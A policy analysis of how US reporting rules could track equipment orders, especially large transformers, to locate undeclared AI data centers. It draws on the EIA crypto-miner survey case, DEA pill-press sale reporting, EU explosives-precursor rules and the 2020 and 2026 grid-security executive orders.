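In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Energy Department, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Miners run warehouses full of specialized computers that earn Bitcoin or similar currencies, so their sites draw power much as data centers do. The miners sued, and EIA dropped the survey about a month after launching it. The case was mainly about procedure, but transformer makers could raise the miners' complaints about secrecy and cost if they were required to report orders. They could also object under competition law, because a few firms dominate their industry.

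### From emergency request to settlement

On January 24, 2024, EIA asked the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for emergency approval of a new survey form, EIA-862. OMB approved it two days later, according to *Texas Blockchain Council v. DOE TRO Granted* (2024), a press release from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented the miners. The survey covered 82 companies (Rowe 2024, *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*) and asked about their electricity consumption and energy suppliers, among other things (Blockworks, *Crypto miner ire over EIA survey bubbles over to the courtroom*).

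Companies had to answer by February 23 and again on the last Friday of each month, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024). On February 9, EIA also proposed continuing the survey for three years. Riot Platforms, a large Bitcoin miner, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued on February 22.

Their main argument rested on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get OMB's approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. The agency normally publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the form to OMB, and the public has another 30 days to comment. If a form lacks valid approval, the government cannot punish anyone for ignoring it.

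An agency can skip most of the normal procedure in an emergency, for instance if its head finds that following it is reasonably likely to cause public harm. EIA argued that a rising Bitcoin price could encourage more mining during a cold snap, when electricity demand was already high. The miners replied that they are among the first customers to cut demand in a cold snap.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas sided with the miners a day after they sued. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024), the court found that EIA's facts probably fell "far short" of justifying an emergency request. EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. The court called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading". It counted the cost of complying as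 irreparable harm because the companies could not recover the money later.

The plaintiffs also claimed that the survey would expose proprietary information. The order mentions this claim but relies on the compliance costs and the threat of enforcement. The court therefore never decided whether the miners' data was too sensitive to collect, or whether EIA could demand it through the normal procedure. Riot said it would welcome a survey that went through public notice and comment, according to Earthjustice's *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*.

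EIA discontinued the survey on February 26, and the parties settled on March 1. The agency agreed to destroy every answer it had received and withdraw the February 9 proposal. NCLA says EIA also agreed to publish a new notice and take comments for 60 days. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, had defended the survey, arguing that utilities, grid operators and regulators lacked the information they needed about miners.

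A survey of equipment orders would have to follow the same procedure. Surveying only the three main makers of large gas turbines would not avoid it, because OMB's rules presume that a request to most of an industry reaches at least ten people. Emergency approval would need evidence of a more specific danger than the general growth of AI, such as someone building an undeclared data center.

### EIA's surveys of data centers

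EIA has moved much more slowly with data centers. In 2025 the government still relied on modeled figures for their electricity use. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate of 176 terawatt-hours for 2023, or about 4.4 percent of US consumption.

The laboratory's later estimates, in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), combine data on planned shipments of computing equipment with modeled electricity use for each device. Sales data can therefore produce a national total without identifying any buyer, but finding an undeclared site requires the details that a national total leaves out.

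In March 2026, EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies, covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC (EIA 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA said the questions covered electricity use, on-site generation, servers and cooling. It also said it would run more pilots in at least three other states by the end of September. After that, it planned a mandatory national survey.

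EIA published its proposal on November 27. Form EIA-872 would cover every data center with at least 1 MW of computing equipment and have about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and EIA wants to begin collecting data that year. EIA doesn't say in the notice whether companies would have to answer.

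Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* reported that the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, then before the Senate, would direct EIA to measure data centers' electricity use. President Trump signed the Act on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

Confidentiality would be harder to settle if equipment makers reported on their customers than if data center owners reported on their own sites, as the miners were asked to do.

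### What one order could reveal

If a rival of the company building the 100 MW site saw an order for three 60 MVA transformers, with a delivery address and date, it would know roughly how much computing the company was planning, where and for which year. The rival could bid for nearby land or ask the local utility for the same power. Landowners could also raise their prices. Transformer makers have secrets too, including their prices, delivery times and customer lists.

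Developers seem to be most protective of exact locations. In 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, asked data center projects more than 250 questions about their water and energy use, and about 95 percent responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers, including GPS coordinates. By December 3, only six had said they were open to it. ERCOT offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates.

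The Texas figures suggest that most developers will tell a government agency things they don't want competitors to read. US law already gives such information some protection. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a company no longer has to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm to qualify for the exemption. It generally needs to show that it keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private. An official who leaks such information can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act.

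A maker's contract with its customer may require it to keep an order secret. Such contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so a compulsory reporting duty would conflict with them less than a voluntary scheme would.

Statistical secrecy offers stronger protection, but it would prevent regulators from using the reports to find undeclared sites. EIA would run its data center survey under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which allows individual answers to be used only for statistics unless the respondent consents. EIA could publish the total electricity use of Ohio's data centers, but it could not tell an AI regulator which site had failed to register. A register for finding undeclared sites would therefore need its own law, which would name the officials who could see each entry and exempt the entries from public records requests.

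The strongest part of the confidentiality objection is that no secrecy law can rule out a leak or a hack. A list of transformer deliveries would interest saboteurs and foreign intelligence services as well as business rivals. The government could limit the damage by collecting only each transformer's rating, delivery year and county at first. It doesn't need prices to find a data center. If 180 MVA of transformers were going to a county with no declared data center or new factory, the regulator could ask the maker for the address.

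Secrecy would also matter less over time, because permit applications, construction work and reporters who identify unnamed customers often reveal a large project before it opens. For a domestic site, a register would mostly have to keep the details secret for the years between the order and the first visible work, though the full list would stay sensitive for longer.

### Why makers can't simply compare their order books

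Makers could in principle pool their records and look for suspicious buyers themselves. Two European cartels show why competition authorities would object.

In January 2007 the European Commission fined makers of gas-insulated switchgear €750.7 million for running a cartel. This equipment seals a substation's high-voltage parts in metal tanks filled with insulating gas. Between 1988 and 2004, cartel members told each other about invitations to bid and coordinated their offers so that each kept an agreed share of the work. Siemens received the largest fine, €396.6 million. ABB paid nothing because it had exposed the cartel. The EU courts later made the Commission recalculate some of the other fines.

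In October 2009 the European Commission fined makers of large power transformers €67.6 million. Under an unwritten agreement between 1999 and 2003, Japanese makers stayed out of the European market and European makers stayed out of Japan's. ABB's fine was €33.75 million, which included an increase for its earlier cartel offense. Siemens was not fined because it had reported this cartel.

Each member of a cartel can win extra business by secretly undercutting the others. Shared order data would expose this cheating and so help hold the cartel together. The data could also lead to higher prices without any agreement, because a maker that knew its rivals' factories were full until 2030 could charge more with little risk of losing the customer.

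Neither fine was for reports required by law. When a company sends its orders to a government under a legal duty, it makes no agreement with its competitors and learns nothing about their orders. The government can also compare orders across makers, which would be dangerous for the makers to do together. If buyers are reserving turbines from several makers at once, as some analysts suspect, an official could match the buyers' names and remove the duplicates.

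The danger returns if the government passes the details back to the industry. In 1992 the European Commission prohibited an information exchange among tractor makers in Britain. The exchange used registration forms filed with the government and let the makers follow each other's sales in detail. The EU courts upheld the decision.

Even totals can reveal too much in a small industry. If an agency announced that three turbine makers had sold 30 GW to data centers in one quarter, a maker that had sold 12 GW would know that its two rivals had sold 18 GW between them. If one of those rivals published its own figure, the other two makers could each work out all three figures. Statistical agencies usually withhold totals that come from so few companies, and an order register would need the same rule. Makers already publish company-wide order figures for investors, so the main risk would come from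 breakdowns by region, customer or size.

If equipment makers shared a list of suspicious buyers and agreed to refuse the same customer, that customer could sue them for an illegal boycott. US banks have a legal safe harbor for sharing suspicions about money laundering, but equipment makers appear to have no equivalent for sharing suspicions about AI sites. A KYC rule should therefore send warnings through the government and let each maker decide separately whether to sell, unless the law bans the sale.

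### How much it would cost, and who would pay

The two EIA forms give a rough range for the cost of reporting. EIA expects the data center survey to take its 1,400 respondents 12,200 hours, or about 8.7 hours each, at $94.94 an hour. The table applies that hourly rate to the roughly 750 large power transformers that American buyers obtained in 2019, assuming one report for each.

| Time for each report | Basis | Cost per report | Cost for 750 reports |
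|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | EIA's estimate for the miner survey | $47 | About $36,000 |
| 8.7 hours | EIA's estimate for the data center survey | $827 | About $620,000 |
| 40 hours | Time the miners said they had already spent | $3,800 | About $2.8 million |

Covering switchgear, generators and chillers as well might produce ten times as many reports. The annual cost would then be between about $360,000 and $28 million.

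The miners had an interest in a high figure and EIA in a low one. For equipment makers, the cost of a simple report would probably fall in the lower half of the range, because their order files already contain the rating, address and delivery date. Even at 40 hours, one report would cost less than 0.02 percent of the $20 million to $30 million that GE Vernova's chief executive estimated for a 100 MW site's substation equipment.

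These estimates leave out the cost of setting up a reporting system, which would most burden small distributors that sell only a few generators a year. They also leave out the work a KYC duty would require. Finding the end user behind an EPC contractor or a shell company could take far longer than copying details from an order, and a wrong answer could expose the seller to a penalty.

Because customers wait years for delivery, makers could probably pass most of the cost of complying on to them in new contracts, but not in existing fixed-price ones. Many of these customers are utilities, which recover equipment costs through electricity bills, so households would pay part of the cost of a rule aimed at AI developers. Exempting utilities would avoid this but would leave the transformers they buy to serve AI campuses unreported. A fee on data center developers would be fairer, but the government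 would first have to identify them.

Even an inexpensive report is wasteful if nobody uses it. EIA already has experience with reports from equipment sellers through Form EIA-63B, on which companies have reported solar module shipments. In 2025 the agency proposed dropping the form, and the summary in PRIA's *Federal Energy Agency Extends Its Electricity Data Paperwork* cites the burden of collecting the data.

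## The reporting duty on sellers of pill presses

US drug law already requires sellers of some ordinary factory machines to report every sale. These include tableting machines, or pill presses, which squeeze powder into tablets, and encapsulating machines, which fill capsules. Makers of medicines and vitamins use both, but drug traffickers also use presses to turn fentanyl, a very strong opioid, into counterfeit medicines. A tabletop press can make up to 5,000 pills an hour, according to Senator Crapo's *Crapo, Moody Target Fentanyl Pill Presses in New Legislation*. At that rate, one press running nonstop would need just over a year to make the roughly 45 million fentanyl pills that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized in 2025.

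The duty comes from a section of the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law, that also covers chemicals used to make drugs (21 U.S.C. 830). DEA's regulations give the details (21 CFR part 1310). The definitions set no minimum size or price and include hand-operated presses, so a buyer can't avoid the rule by ordering several small machines.

### What a seller must do

The rules apply to anyone who makes, distributes, imports or exports one of these machines, according to DEA's *Regulated Machines (Tableting and Encapsulating)*. Sellers don't have to register with DEA first (Gilbert, *Stop the Presses! DEA and DOJ Fine eBay for not Reporting Sales*, 2024), so the agency has no ready list of them.

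The seller must identify the buyer, who must show proof of identity. For an individual or a cash sale, that means at least a signature, a driver's license and one other form of identification, according to DEA's *Notification of Reports for Regulated Machine Import/Export/Domestic Transfer* (2026). The seller must keep a record for two years of the date, the parties, the machine and how it changed hands. Under the 2009 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Content of records and reports*, the record must also include the make, model and serial number, and ordinary business records are enough if they contain the required details. A transformer maker's order file would already hold nearly all of this information.

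The seller must also report the sale to DEA. The table compares the deadlines with the dates for a transformer that a developer orders in January 2027 and receives two and a half years later.

| Event | What the pill-press seller does | Date for the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic buyer places an order | Tells the local DEA office orally | January 2027 |
| The seller ships a domestic order | Files Form 452, an online report, within 15 days | July 2029 |
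| A machine approaches a port | Files Form 452 at least 15 days before it arrives, then waits for a transaction number | June 2029 |
| The importer receives the machine | Reports the details within 30 days | By August 2029 |

The gap between the oral and written reports hardly matters for a press that ships within days, but for a transformer the oral report would provide nearly all the early warning. A phone call to a local office may not leave a record that officials can search. DEA once asked for the call only "whenever possible", according to *DEA Regulations for Tablet Press and Capsule Filler Sales*, by the equipment dealer Federal Equipment Company. A transformer rule would work better if the seller had to file a written report when it took the order, and again if the rating or address changed.

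Imports are a bigger problem. DEA says the domestic reporting duties start once the importer has received the machine, so the order triggers no report. About 80 percent of the US supply of power transformers is imported, so a direct copy of the pill-press rule would give early notice of only about one unit in five.

Import reports give DEA some control over the shipment, because the importer can't proceed without a transaction number. If DEA sends importers or exporters a description of a particular person, they also need its approval to complete a shipment involving that person. A regulator with similar powers could hold a transformer at the port while it asked who the end user was.

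The importer must then report its own sale to a customer as a separate transaction. Under a similar rule for transformers, a foreign maker's US branch would report the import and then its sale to an EPC contractor. If the rule also counted the contractor's handover to the plant's owner, another report would name the owner. These separate reports would identify who is behind the buyer of record more reliably than a single report from the maker, although the owner still might not be the company using the computers. Reporting each transaction would also cover resales of second-hand units.

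### The eBay settlement

DEA doesn't appear to publish how many Form 452 reports it receives or how many lead to an investigation. Its largest case under these rules was against eBay, which the government accused of ignoring the identification, record-keeping and reporting rules for thousands of presses and encapsulating machines that people bought through its site (DEA, *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations*, 2024). Gilbert says the alleged failures began in October 2015, more than eight years before the settlement.

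Hundreds of the people who bought pill presses on eBay had also bought counterfeit molds, stamps or dies, which give a pill the markings of a real medicine. Prosecutors had won cases against many of the press buyers for trafficking counterfeit pills.

eBay denied the allegations and disputed that the Controlled Substances Act applied to it, according to Seal (2024), in *EBay to Settle DOJ's Pill Press Probe for $59 Million*. The settlement left both questions undecided. eBay agreed to keep its ban on listing the machines and to report any sales that slipped through. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *eBay and the Department of Justice settle over pill press sales* (2024) is more favorable to the company. The group, which campaigns against counterfeit medicines, says it had already seen eBay suppress these sales successfully.

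When the law requires a report of every sale, a missing report is a violation whatever the seller believed, so the government's case did not depend on eBay having suspected any particular buyer. The $59 million was 5,900 times the maximum fine for ignoring a section 705 survey, and a penalty on this scale could matter even to a large equipment maker.

eBay's dispute over whether the law covered it is a warning for anyone drafting a transformer rule. Brokers and EPC contractors could make the same argument unless the rule names them. A regulator would probably notice a large transformer factory that never filed, since there are few enough to list. It would have more trouble spotting a small dealer in generators.

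### Bills to tighten the duty

The current rules have not kept presses away from traffickers. Police have seized illicit presses in 43 states, and Senator Cornyn cites reports that these are only a small share of the machines in use. Senator Moody says traffickers often import presses in pieces and assemble them in the United States. Many of these machines probably never appeared on a Form 452, so the seizures are better evidence of evasion than of whether the reports are useful.

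Cornyn and five other U.S. senators introduced the *Fight Illicit Pill Presses Act* in September 2025. It would require serial numbers on the machines, punches and dies, and require sellers to file the numbers with DEA. The House version, H.R. 5880, would extend the record-keeping and reporting duties to critical parts, according to the congressional news service Legis1.

Another bill, the PRESS Act, would make it a crime to import press equipment with the intent to make illegal drugs. The Stop Pills That Kill Act would raise penalties for making fentanyl and require DEA to draw up a plan against counterfeit pills. A House subcommittee approved all three bills by voice vote on July 15, 2026, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Health Subcommittee Advances Three Bills to Safeguard Communities*. The full committee passed the Stop Pills That Kill Act on July 21, according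 to the bill's sponsor, Congressman Gabe Evans (2026). The serial-number bill was on the same meeting's agenda, but it is unclear whether it has gone further.

Morgan Griffith, the subcommittee's chairman, said the bills would together support a "closed system of distribution" like the one for controlled drugs, in which companies that make or distribute the drugs must register with DEA (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Griffith Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Health Markup*). Extending the registration requirement to pill presses would give the agency a list of sellers, which it now lacks.

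Large transformers already carry serial numbers on their nameplates. If inspectors found an undeclared data center, they could read the plates, ask the manufacturers for the buyer's name and look for other deliveries to that buyer. Importing a large transformer in pieces would also be much harder than importing a press that way, because assembly requires drying ovens and a high-voltage test hall.

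### Reporting only suspicious sales

The European Union takes a different approach to chemicals that people can turn into explosives, such as acetone and concentrated hydrogen peroxide. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, generally bars the public from buying the most dangerous ones above set concentrations. Businesses can buy them, but the seller must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep that information for 18 months.

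Sellers must report a suspicious sale, or an attempted one, to the authorities within 24 hours of deciding that it is suspicious, and they may refuse to complete it. They don't have to report ordinary sales. The regulation's examples of warning signs include a customer who can't explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or combination, won't prove their identity, or insists on paying large sums in cash. The regulation expressly covers online marketplaces.

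Section 830 of American drug law requires a report of every press sale, but for chemicals it mainly requires sellers to report extraordinary quantities, odd methods of payment or delivery, and other signs of illegal use. Distributors of controlled medicines also have to report suspicious orders, such as a sudden fivefold increase, although they can still ship an order they have reported, according to Healthcare Packaging. Chemicals and medicines ship routinely and constantly, while a press is an occasional purchase that can make pills for years, and a large transformer is more like a press in this respect.

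### Both rules applied to the 100 MW site

The table shows what a government would learn about the site's transformers under each rule, assuming the every-order rule applies to units of 50 MVA or more and doesn't add orders together.

| How the buyer obtains the transformers | Report every order | Report only suspicious orders |
|---|---|---|
| The developer orders three 60 MVA units openly for an AI data center | Buyer, rating and address | Nothing, because the order looks normal |
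| A new company orders them for a fictitious smelter | A false end use, but an address that officials can check | Something only if the maker doubts the story |
| A utility orders them to serve the data center | A utility and a substation address | Nothing |
| Two companies each order three 25 MVA units from different makers | Nothing | Nothing, unless one maker learns of the other order |

Reporting every order works better in the first three cases, mainly because it doesn't depend on the maker's judgment. The split order gets past both rules, though the every-order rule would catch it if the government added up all makers' orders for one address.

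An order for the site's transformers might look suspicious if:

- The stated use doesn't fit the equipment. An aluminum smelter runs on direct current, so a real one would normally also need special rectifier transformers.
- The buyer can't provide the electrical details of the connection, or name the utility or power plant on the other side of it.
- Two supposedly unrelated buyers send the same engineers to the factory tests, or give neighboring addresses.
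- The buyer wants delivery to a storage yard and turns down help with installation.
- The buyer asks for many small units when a few large ones would cost less and do the same job.

Honest buyers do most of these things too. Utilities keep spare transformers in storage yards, developers building in phases may prefer smaller units, and developers also buy through project companies with uninformative names. Reporting every such order would make the useful reports hard to find, but a maker that reported none could usually defend its decision. Makers would also be reluctant to report a customer who might place another large order next year.

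The harder problem is that a transformer maker has no crime to look for. A chemical seller knows the danger is that a buyer will make a bomb, but building an AI data center is legal, and a transformer does the same job whether the computers train a dangerous model or store photographs. A suspicious-order rule would need some other law for the buyer to break, such as a requirement to register large AI sites. The maker could then ask for either a registration number for the address or a signed statement that the site is not an AI data center, and report any buyer who gave neither.

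Pill presses have lawful uses, but the eBay investigators could look at what else the buyers had purchased. Someone who buys both a press and a die that copies a real medicine's markings is unlikely to have an innocent reason. The closest equivalent for a transformer would be a large purchase of AI chips by the same owner. The transformer maker wouldn't see that order, and even if it did, it would learn only that the site was for AI.

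In other ways, large transformers are easier to track than presses. A 60 MVA unit weighs tens of tons and comes from a limited number of factories. American buyers obtained roughly 750 large units in 2019, which would have produced about three reports per working day. A small office could check each address against building permits and a register of AI sites.

These advantages are smaller for smaller transformers. Many more companies make 2.5 MVA units, and three of those could power a 6 MW site that could break a strict limit on AI training. A suspicious-order rule would be more practical for small transformers, generators and chillers, since most of them go to ordinary buildings. The rule would still need a registration law that gave sellers something definite to check, and a careful buyer could avoid the rule.

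## US grid-security orders on transformers, 2020 to 2026

Donald Trump signed orders in 2020 and 2026 that let the US Energy Department block purchases of foreign grid equipment it considers dangerous. To apply them, the department has to ask where a transformer or turbine came from. A regulator looking for AI sites would want to know the equipment's destination, which often involves the same paperwork, so the newer order is a plausible place to add a duty to name the end user.

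### The 2020 order and the transformer sent to Sandia

A large transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil, but the electronics attached to it may be vulnerable to hacking. Many units have a tap changer, which adjusts the voltage, and sensors that track temperature and gas in the oil. The controllers may be connected to a network. Officials feared that a foreign maker could leave a "backdoor", a hidden way into the electronics, and use it to damage the unit or switch it off.

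In 2019 a transformer made by the Chinese company Jiangsu Huapeng arrived in Houston on its way to a substation in Colorado. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2020 that federal officials had instead sent it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico for inspection. The government has never published what Sandia found. A former member of Trump's National Security Council staff later said that inspectors had found hardware that would let someone in China switch the transformer off, but nobody has released evidence for this.

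Officials could divert this transformer without any reporting duty because they already knew about it through the buyer, the Western Area Power Administration, which is part of the Energy Department. They would not have had that inside knowledge of a transformer bound for a private data center.

Executive Order 13920, which Trump signed on May 1, 2020, declared a national emergency and authorized the energy secretary, for one year, to prohibit purchases and installations of certain equipment from "foreign adversary" countries. The Department of Energy named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as adversaries. That July, the department published a request for information, *Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* (2020), asking companies how they found weak points in their supply chains. It received 98 comments, according to Power Magazine, which described "crippling uncertainty"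 among buyers while the rules were pending. The US Chamber of Commerce (2021) complained that the order's ambiguous scope had halted or delayed installation and maintenance across the country.

The department used the power once. Its prohibition order of December 17, 2020 applied to "a limited number of utilities" (Federal Register, 2021), those supplying critical defense facilities. It barred them from acquiring or installing Chinese-linked transformers, circuit breakers and similar equipment rated at 69,000 volts or more on the part of the grid that fed those facilities. The prohibition took effect on January 16, 2021. President Biden suspended the 2020 executive order four days later, the Department of Energy (2021) revoked the prohibition in April, and the emergency lapsed on May 1 because Biden did not renew it.

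The December order is a useful precedent in one respect, because it covered equipment based on both who made it and whom it would serve. The department had therefore already treated a transformer's destination as a matter of grid security.

### The order of August 26, 2026

The second order, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), is Executive Order 14421 in the version filed with the Federal Register. The copy on the White House website carries the number 14420, which some early commentary repeats. The order was renumbered, according to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), and 14421 is the number to cite.

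News reports called it a ban, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it doesn't prohibit all foreign equipment. A transaction must involve foreign-produced equipment and some foreign interest in the property, and must have been "initiated" after August 26. Even then it is lawful until the energy secretary, working with other departments, makes two findings:

- The equipment, or a critical component, software or service that goes with it, comes from a company that a "Covered Foreign Entity" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over.
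- The transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage, remote interference or supply disruption, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

Covered Foreign Entities are governments under a US arms embargo or similar sanctions, and companies subject to those governments. The secretary can add others. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, notes that of these countries, only China is generally thought to be a major supplier. The first finding still covers much more than Chinese brands. A European company's factory in China is subject to Chinese jurisdiction, and a transformer assembled in Mexico could be covered because of one Chinese controller. Derentz, Willey and Bazilian (2026), in *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right*, raise the same issue of Chinese-origin components inside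 equipment from allied countries. However, "foreign-produced" means not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States, so a unit assembled in Ohio from Chinese parts may not be covered at all.

The secretary may publish a list of prequalified equipment and vendors that are exempt from the prohibition, and may license otherwise prohibited transactions. After making the two findings, the secretary can also impose conditions on equipment already in service, including requirements to identify, monitor, disconnect or remove it. The order doesn't create a general register of installed equipment. It mentions an inventory only in an instruction to send the president recommendations on how to identify, inventory, isolate, monitor or replace risky items.

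The order's list includes most of the electrical equipment a large data center buys, but it covers only items used in the substations, control rooms and power stations of the "bulk-power system", meaning the transmission network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. Under the order, this system includes lines of 69,000 volts or more and excludes local distribution. The table applies this wording to the 100 MW site, and its last column is an interpretation that a rule could change.

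| Equipment | On the list? | Covered at a data center? |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage transformers and circuit breakers | Yes | Probably in a utility's substation, less clearly in one that the developer owns |
| Backup generators | Yes | Doubtful, since they stand behind the customer's meter |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | Yes, if they support critical infrastructure | Depends on whether the data center counts as critical |
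| Gas turbines on the site | Yes | More likely if the plant also supplies the grid |
| Low-voltage switchgear | No | No |
| Chillers and coolant distribution units | No | No |

Davis Wright Tremaine warns data center developers about this uncertainty and about the order's failure to define "initiated". A turbine buyer may pay a deposit in early 2026, sign a firm order in 2027 and install the machine in 2031, and any of these steps could count as initiating the transaction. The order also treats installation as a transaction in its own right, so Morgan Lewis thinks owners could be unable to install Chinese equipment that is already in the country.

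### The rulemaking and the industry's response

The energy secretary has 120 days, until December 24, 2026, to publish implementing rules. Recommendations on federal purchasing are due about two months later. On September 9 the department published a request for information on eight topics, including the scope of the order, supply chains and remote access, licensing, prequalification and equipment already installed (Mayer Brown, 2026). Comments closed on October 9. The department does not appear to have published any implementing rule by early December.

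Two of the department's questions come close to end use, though none of the eight topics is about finding data centers. One question concerns criteria for judging how critical a system is and what would follow if it failed. For a transformer, those consequences are hard to judge without knowing which substation it is for and whom that substation supplies. The other question concerns what a license application should contain.

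Industry groups mostly accepted the aim but disliked the method. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reported in November that stakeholders wanted restrictions based on what equipment can do instead of where it comes from. If the department agreed, its rule would focus on inverters, controllers and other equipment that accepts remote commands. Plain transformers would get less attention, and an AI regulator would learn less from the scheme.

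Bridget Bartol of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association told Utility Dive in August that manufacturers needed "a lot more clarity" about which entities are covered, particularly for software. The uncertainty has already affected purchases. The project developer Levona reopened its procurement after the order and began qualifying alternatives, according to pv magazine's *When the rules change faster than the project* (2026).

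The older comments are more useful on who should report. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, told the department in an earlier round that electric companies are not the ones who know what is inside the equipment, Utility Dive reported. PSE (2021), another commenter, called it "time-consuming and ineffective" to ask utilities for the origin of hardware and software, and suggested that regulators require manufacturers to disclose it. That is sensible for origin, but the buyer knows the end use of the site, and the manufacturer may have only the buyer's word for it. A form covering both origin and end use would need answers from the manufacturer and the buyer.

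*Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System* (Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo, 2026) proposed a lighter approach, in which the department would investigate only components with price spikes, shrinking supply or heavy dependence on one country. Its analysis of public import data from 2016 to 2025 flagged large power transformers, among other items. Public trade statistics don't include buyers' names or delivery addresses, so this method would serve the order's purpose but give an AI regulator no information about individual sites. The proposal also weakens any claim that grid security requires a record of every equipment order.

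### What the emergency law allows

Both orders rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that presidents mostly use for sanctions. A president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest.

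Under a separate clause, 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(2), the president may require any person to keep a full record of a transaction covered by the statute and to provide complete information about it under oath, before, during or after it takes place. The government can also demand the related contracts and letters. The Treasury Department's sanctions office uses this kind of power to require companies to report frozen property within 10 business days.

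This is a stronger tool than the Defense Production Act surveys for getting reports on imported equipment. It expressly covers transactions that have not happened yet, and a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. That penalty could be $40 million to $60 million for the 100 MW site's substation equipment, far more than the fine for ignoring a survey.

The government has already tried to use this law to impose a know-your-customer duty for AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models with potential for malicious use. The proposal left out domestic customers because the statute is about foreign threats and foreign property.

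In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, rejecting the government's argument that the power to "regulate" importation includes the power to tax it. The ruling probably does little to weaken the grid order, because the statute explicitly lets presidents prohibit imports and require reports. It makes broader uses of the statute harder to defend. Judges who rejected the government's reading of "regulate" are unlikely to accept that a clause about information on foreign property authorizes a national register of data centers.

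An older limit, in 50 U.S.C. 1701(b), may matter more. The president may use these powers only against the threat named in the emergency declaration, and a new threat needs a new declaration. The August order names the foreign supply of grid equipment as the threat. That does not cover an American company that builds an undeclared data center with transformers that pose no security risk, and it would be hard to describe the company as a foreign threat.

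The new grid emergency also ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents routinely renew sanctions emergencies for decades, but Biden let the 2020 grid emergency expire, and a reporting duty based on the new one could lapse the same way.

### What an AI regulator could learn, and how to add the end user

One advantage of a licensing scheme would be that the government might learn of a site years before its equipment is delivered. The ban can apply from the moment a transaction begins, so a careful buyer would seek a license before paying a nonrefundable deposit.

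The government would learn of very few data center transformer purchases through the order, because most imported grid equipment comes from Mexico, Southeast Asia and Europe, according to RMI, an energy research group. A developer who buys three 60 MVA units from an American factory would file nothing, and one who buys from a prequalified vendor's Mexican plant probably wouldn't either. Somebody trying to hide a site would have no reason to choose the one kind of supplier whose sales require a license. The order also favors American-made equipment, so it will cover fewer purchases if it succeeds in shifting buyers to American factories.

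The smallest legal change would be to add the delivery address and the main customer that the equipment will serve to the license application in the implementing rule. Congress would not have to act. Both entries have a legitimate grid-security purpose, because the 2020 prohibition depended on which facilities a utility supplied, and the 2026 order cites data centers and AI among the reasons a grid attack would now do more damage. The department could also make prequalification conditional on vendors reporting the same information for their American deliveries every quarter. That would extend the reporting to the large foreign makers, which account for most of the trade.

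A reporting rule covering all imported large power transformers would produce about 615 reports a year at 2019 volumes. It would not cover the roughly 135 made in domestic factories, and Congress would have to pass a law to include them.

An agency that could search customs filings for transformers could partly identify who receives them without requiring new reports. Importers already have to name a consignee and, for cargo arriving by sea, the party to whom the goods will go. But the filings arrive close to the shipment date, long after the order, and the consignee may be a contractor or a freight company.

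The main argument for combining the two aims is cost, since the same sales staff would fill in one form and the Energy Department would already have people who understand transformers. But if officials mainly used the answers to look for AI developers, a company could challenge the end-user question as a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason for it appeared contrived. 1701(b) would give a challenger a second argument.

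The grid scheme also works best when utilities and manufacturers are candid about weaknesses in their own equipment, and they would be less candid if the same records could trigger an investigation of a large customer. A database that combined those weaknesses with addresses and the names of major customers would be far more useful to a saboteur than a list of deliveries. Every extra license check also delays equipment that already takes more than two years to arrive, which would turn utilities against a rule that most now say they support.

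The address is worth collecting under the grid rule because the department needs it anyway. A separate statute should cover the search for AI sites. It could let an AI regulator request the addresses of large transformers without seeing the security findings, and it could impose the same duty on domestic makers.

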